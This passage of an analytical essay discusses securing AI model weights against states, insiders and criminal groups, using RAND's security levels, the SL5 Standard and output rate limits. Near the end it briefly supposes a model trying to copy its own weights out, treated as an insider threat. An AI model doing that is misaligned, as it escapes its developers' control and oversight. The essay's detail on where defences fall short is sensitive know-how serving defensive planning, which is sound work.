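The Board's definitions do not fit attackers who use AI agents well. An agent could supply the code, the means of delivery and the plan, which would leave its user in Tier I however capable the agent was. But if the agent writes new tools or discovers unknown flaws, the attack has the abilities of Tier II or III. Defining the lowest tier by dependence on others made sense in 2013, when borrowed tools mostly exploited known flaws, but it no longer does if the tool can find new ones.

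RAND's definitions work better because they compare an operation with a specified team, but they don't specify whether the ten professionals in OC3 have AI agents. If the team has only the tools of 2024, many more small groups now qualify as OC3. If it has current tools, one person with an agent may still fall short of the team, but the category as a whole has become more dangerous and its feasibility scores are out of date. Either reading is workable, but a developer has to choose one before using the scale to plan its defences.

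AI can do much of the work of programmers, speed up attacks and write convincing messages, but it does not give a small group legal cover, control of a telephone network or an agent who has spent years inside a company. Better hacking tools would help only a little with planting a job candidate or gaining leverage over a company, for instance through an investor who pushes it to share access. AI should therefore make it easier to reach the technical level of OC3 than the full range of OC4 or OC5 capabilities. Headcount and budget remain useful for describing spies, physical operations and state infrastructure, but to judge hacking ability, a developer needs direct tests of what AI systems can do.

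### The objection to a single scale

A single ranking does not show why an attacker wants the weights, and it can put very different attackers on the same level. OC3, for example, includes terrorist organisations, industrial spies, criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The Defense Science Board separated intent from capability when it analysed risk, although a few of its tier definitions mention motives. *STIX™ Version 2.0. Part 1* (2017) makes finer distinctions, with separate vocabularies for motivation, resources and sophistication.

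RAND defended its single scale on practical grounds. Some AI companies had promised to strengthen security as their models became more dangerous, and they often defined the required level by the attackers it should stop. A company and a government cannot discuss such a promise unless they mean roughly the same thing by each level. RAND observed that general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. That may work when a breach would mostly harm the organisation itself, but RAND thought it a problem when a theft could harm the public.

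This is a good argument for ranking defences, but it does not show that attackers can be ranked on a single scale. One attacker clearly outranks another only if it is at least as strong in every respect. An insider has more access than a crime syndicate but usually less technical skill, so neither outranks the other. RAND takes a cautious approach by including defences against both in SL3. A company may adopt some protection it doesn't need, but it is less likely to prepare for syndicates and overlook insiders.

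Intent is harder to account for. RAND mostly assumed a foreign state acting in secret when it scored the feasibility of attacks. A terrorist group with the same skills may not care about secrecy, and the Board doubted that terrorists could be deterred at all, so RAND's scores for violent or conspicuous methods may be too low for such a group. A developer that expects such attackers should raise those scores, even if the group's people and budget exactly match OC3.

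## Whether weights can be protected from the strongest states

In 2013 the Defense Science Board concluded that the United States could not keep the strongest states out of all its military systems, and it recommended a different strategy for each pair of tiers. Only part of this advice suits model weights. A developer cannot undo the theft of its weights, but it can keep these large files in a few places, so they are easier to isolate than all of a military's systems.

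### The Board's strategy for each pair of tiers

The task force treated risk as a function of the threat, a system's vulnerabilities and the consequences of losing the system. It found no credible way to reduce any of these to zero, so it recommended working on all three together.

Patching and other ordinary defences can stop Tiers I and II. The task force wanted every military network to meet minimum standards and have tools to detect intruders. It did not expect to deter terrorists and lone hackers, so it saw defence as the only option against them.

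Some Tier III and IV attacks will succeed despite patching, so the military also has to manage the consequences, for instance by cutting off affected systems and keeping essential work going.

The Defense Science Board thought a full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible. Commercial operating systems had grown to nearly 50 million lines of code. Testing one completely would have taken years, and tests can never prove that a system has no weaknesses. A defender also has to cover every route, because an attacker can concentrate on the weakest. The United States would therefore have to deter these states and make sure some of its forces could still fight after a successful attack.

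Those forces were the nuclear arsenal and a small number of conventional weapons, such as long-range bombers and submarines with cruise missiles. For example, the task force suggested setting aside 20 aircraft, identified by tail number, from a fleet of hundreds. These aircraft would stay isolated from the general forces and have no other role. Protecting every military system to that standard was "neither feasible nor affordable".

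That last judgement is about protecting everything. An AI developer can avoid that problem by protecting very little, and the judgement leaves open whether such a small target can be secured. But the task force also wrote that, with the technology of the time, nobody could defend "with confidence" against the most sophisticated attacks, and a developer faces that problem however little it protects.

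### How much carries over to weights

The Defense Science Board's case for deterrence applies poorly to the theft of model weights. The Board expected deterrence to work because only a few states had Tier V and VI capabilities, those states had much to lose, and the United States was confident it could identify who was behind an attack that threatened the country's existence. A developer may not notice a theft of weights or be able to identify the thief. In its account of espionage, the Board also said that foreign intruders had been in US systems for years and were "almost never deterred". A company can't threaten a state with retaliation, so it would depend on its government to do so.

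Managing the consequences of an attack is also harder for weights than for aircraft. If an attacker disables three of the 20 protected aircraft, the other 17 can still fly, but stealing one of 20 copies of a model's weights is enough to lose the secret, so the extra copies only add targets. The computing power needed to run the model would be little obstacle to a state. RAND put the cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

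Isolation is the part of the strategy best suited to weights. RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. Most people who use weights don't need to read the files directly, but many employees have to know a model's architecture.

Their size also helps, because a developer can limit how quickly data leaves the machines that hold them. If the weights take up *S* bytes, the thief can compress them by a factor of *c*, and the connection carries *R* bytes per second, copying them out takes

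*S* / (*cR*) seconds.

If the weights take up two terabytes and outbound data is limited to 100 kilobytes per second, copying them out takes about 231 days, or 23 days if the thief first compresses them to a tenth of their size. An OC5 operation can last for years, so this limit only gives the defender time to notice the theft. At one kilobyte per second, the theft takes 63 years without compression and about six with it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how much compression helps a thief.

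The strict limit of one kilobyte per second allows only about 170 words of English text each second. That may be enough for a small group of researchers, but not for a public service with millions of users. Serving the public also puts copies of the weights in more places. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that companies train models on fairly uniform and tightly controlled clusters but run them for customers on rented chips, in shared data centres and in many regions. The same weight files stay in use there for millions of requests.

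A developer can therefore isolate a model it keeps for its own research much more easily than one it sells. Unlike the Board's protected aircraft, which had no second role, a commercial model usually also has to serve customers.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

RAND designed SL4 to defend against a leading state's standard operations (OC4) and SL5 to defend against its top-priority operations (OC5). The table lists some of the main measures each level adds.

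| Area | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on the rate of output | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |
| Leaks through heat, power use or radio signals | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest such attacks | Added noise, time delays and a constant response time |
| Physical access | More guards, a log of all access, no personal devices nearby | Supervision of everybody who enters, and rigorous inspection of devices |
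| Suppliers | Audits of the code in staff devices, and a strict list of permitted software | Hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| People | Tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |
| Independent security layers | Four | Eight |

At SL4 and above, RAND doesn't trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. For example, a limit on output has to be built into a physical device, because an attacker with enough zero-days could switch off one set in software. RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it.

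The extra layers guard against a state that may have a large stock of zero-days. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, and the layers are independent, it gets through four about 6% of the time and eight about 0.4% of the time. But independence is hard to achieve. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single weakness, such as a corrupt administrator or a flawed chip used throughout the system, defeats every layer at once. The attacker's overall chance is then about 11% with four layers and 5% with eight. Past a certain point, removing shared weaknesses reduces the risk more than adding layers.

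In 2024, RAND judged that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", because some of the necessary products did not exist yet. It did not consider SL5 physically impossible, since it had left out measures that needed novel research or might never work. Companies would have to develop the missing products, probably with help from the national security community. RAND particularly wanted a device that holds the weights and lets other machines run the model without reading them, much as banks keep encryption keys in hardware modules.

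Some risk remains even at SL5. If a system had an 80% chance of stopping each top-priority operation and faced three independent attempts, it would lose its weights about half the time.

### Why the experts disagree

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about defences as well as about the strongest attackers. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed over details of SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that the SL3 benchmark was already enough to the belief that no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

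Past breaches count against the view that weights can be protected from the strongest states. RAND lists US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The opposite view is harder to test because states rarely publicise their failed attacks, so the public record omits many cases where a defence held.

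The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them was cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Some called limits on output an incredibly useful tool with little effect on legitimate work, but others said they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. The arithmetic above suggests one reason for the dispute over output limits: a limit tight enough to stop a patient thief may be workable for a research cluster but severely disrupt a public service.

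The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a major improvement that developers could make soon, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

The public record does little to settle the argument. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is weak evidence of safety because a theft can go unnoticed or stay secret. RAND had earlier counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Those cases show that weights can leak without an elaborate state operation.

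### The SL5 Standard

The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much more detailed design for SL5. It was published on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. About 100 people work on the group's technical side, including security engineers from leading AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

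The draft covers ten families of controls, adds its requirements to NIST's existing catalogue, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It is written mainly with a developer close to automating AI research in mind, and cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The draft argues that at that stage, a model's economic value comes increasingly from the developer's own research and less from customers. If this is right, isolation sacrifices less of the model's value at the same time as theft becomes more dangerous.

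In the design, the developer builds a network with no outside connections and places the weights in even more isolated areas within it, called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only tested, cryptographically signed code. A physical limit on bandwidth is meant to stop anyone from copying the weights out even if every other measure fails. Larger transfers require encrypted storage devices.

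The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They are shielded against radio signals and have no windows unless safety codes require them. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Experiments designed by AI models run outside the enclaves, so researchers can still test code that nobody has fully reviewed.

Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt an AI system. They also doubt that encryption can adequately secure long-distance links between enclaves against a state. If it can't, training one model across several sites may become impractical. One speculative workaround is to carry updates between sites on physical media once a day.

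Nvidia's Blackwell chips also fall short of the Standard, which calls for the AI chip to protect itself. Their features for isolating memory and verifying code depend on a separate processor in the host machine. Chipmakers' security claims also exclude physical attacks, which a state might well attempt. Confidential computing has come closer to practical use since RAND's experts endorsed it, but the commercial versions are not secure enough for SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, still ranked protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security, and proposed dedicated hardware to do it.

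### Which attackers developers plan for

Developers' public commitments are mostly well below SL5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had promised to secure their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public security commitment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, quotes Anthropic's list of the groups its ASL-3 Security Standard covers: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". The list is close to RAND's description of OC3. It includes a state that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but not one that spends a year trying to break into Anthropic. The company expected to need a higher standard against state-level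 theft later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

The assessment gave Anthropic 10% on whether it had set measurable security thresholds, because the company described only vaguely how many resources it would devote to containment. Outsiders can learn what a developer is aiming for from a list of attackers, but not how likely the defence is to succeed.

The SL5 Standard thanks the chief information security officer of OpenAI, the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for their contributions, but notes that this does not imply endorsement. Their involvement suggests that security staff take the threat seriously but does not commit any of the three companies to SL5.

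In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out steps the company was taking to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One was to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He was reportedly prepared to extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

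Six weeks is enough to tighten access rules or fix known weaknesses, but not to build a shielded data centre or redesign a chip. The delay also matters to Amodei's case against stopping AI development altogether, which he makes partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. A state that steals the weights doesn't have to build the model, so the strength of this reason depends on how well the weights are protected.

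Weight security is also meant to block harmful actions by the models themselves, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among the company's measures for doing so. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy its own weights out as a kind of insider threat, and they expect many of the defences against states to also work against such a model.

### Whether to aim for the top level

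One argument against SL5 is that it would slow research. RAND acknowledged that even SL4 requires significant sacrifices of productivity and convenience, and the measures that would slow work or limit collaboration were the most controversial among its experts. At SL5, a serious fault in a developer's service might take longer to repair because nobody is allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network. The SL5 Standard also bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so an engineer who works directly with the weights can't change a line of code and immediately see the result.

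The benefit is uncertain as well. Suppose that theft would cause a loss *L*, and that moving from SL3 to SL5 would lower its probability from *p* to *q*. The move is worthwhile if

(*p* − *q*)*L*

exceeds its cost. Experts who think SL3 is enough believe that *p* is already small. Those who think nothing hinders the strongest states believe that *q* is almost as large as *p*. Despite their opposite views of the threat, both groups should expect little from SL5. The case for it depends on a position between theirs, in which a determined state would probably defeat SL3 but often fail against SL5. Past breaches make the first half of that position credible. The second half is a judgement about a system that nobody has built.

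Protecting the weights may also push a state towards other routes, such as recruiting former employees for what they know about training. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights rated this as feasible even for amateurs. The state would still need the computing power and data to train its own model, so secure weights could delay it and add to its expenses without preventing it from building a comparable system. The value of that delay depends on how far ahead the developer is.

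Supporters reply that a developer can start preparing now without accepting slower research yet, and that it has to. Chipmakers need years to add security features, and customers can't influence a design once it is finished. Shielded buildings also take years. RAND similarly advised in 2024 that a developer expecting to climb several security levels within a few years should begin the slowest measures early, alongside the work on lower levels.

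This plan answers the objection about slower research well, because most of the restrictions would begin only when the developer activated SL5. It answers doubts about whether SL5 would work less well, since early preparation for an ineffective defence would be wasted. The plan also depends on recognising a dangerous model at least six months ahead. If a state copies the weights during those six months, activating SL5 afterwards will protect only later models.
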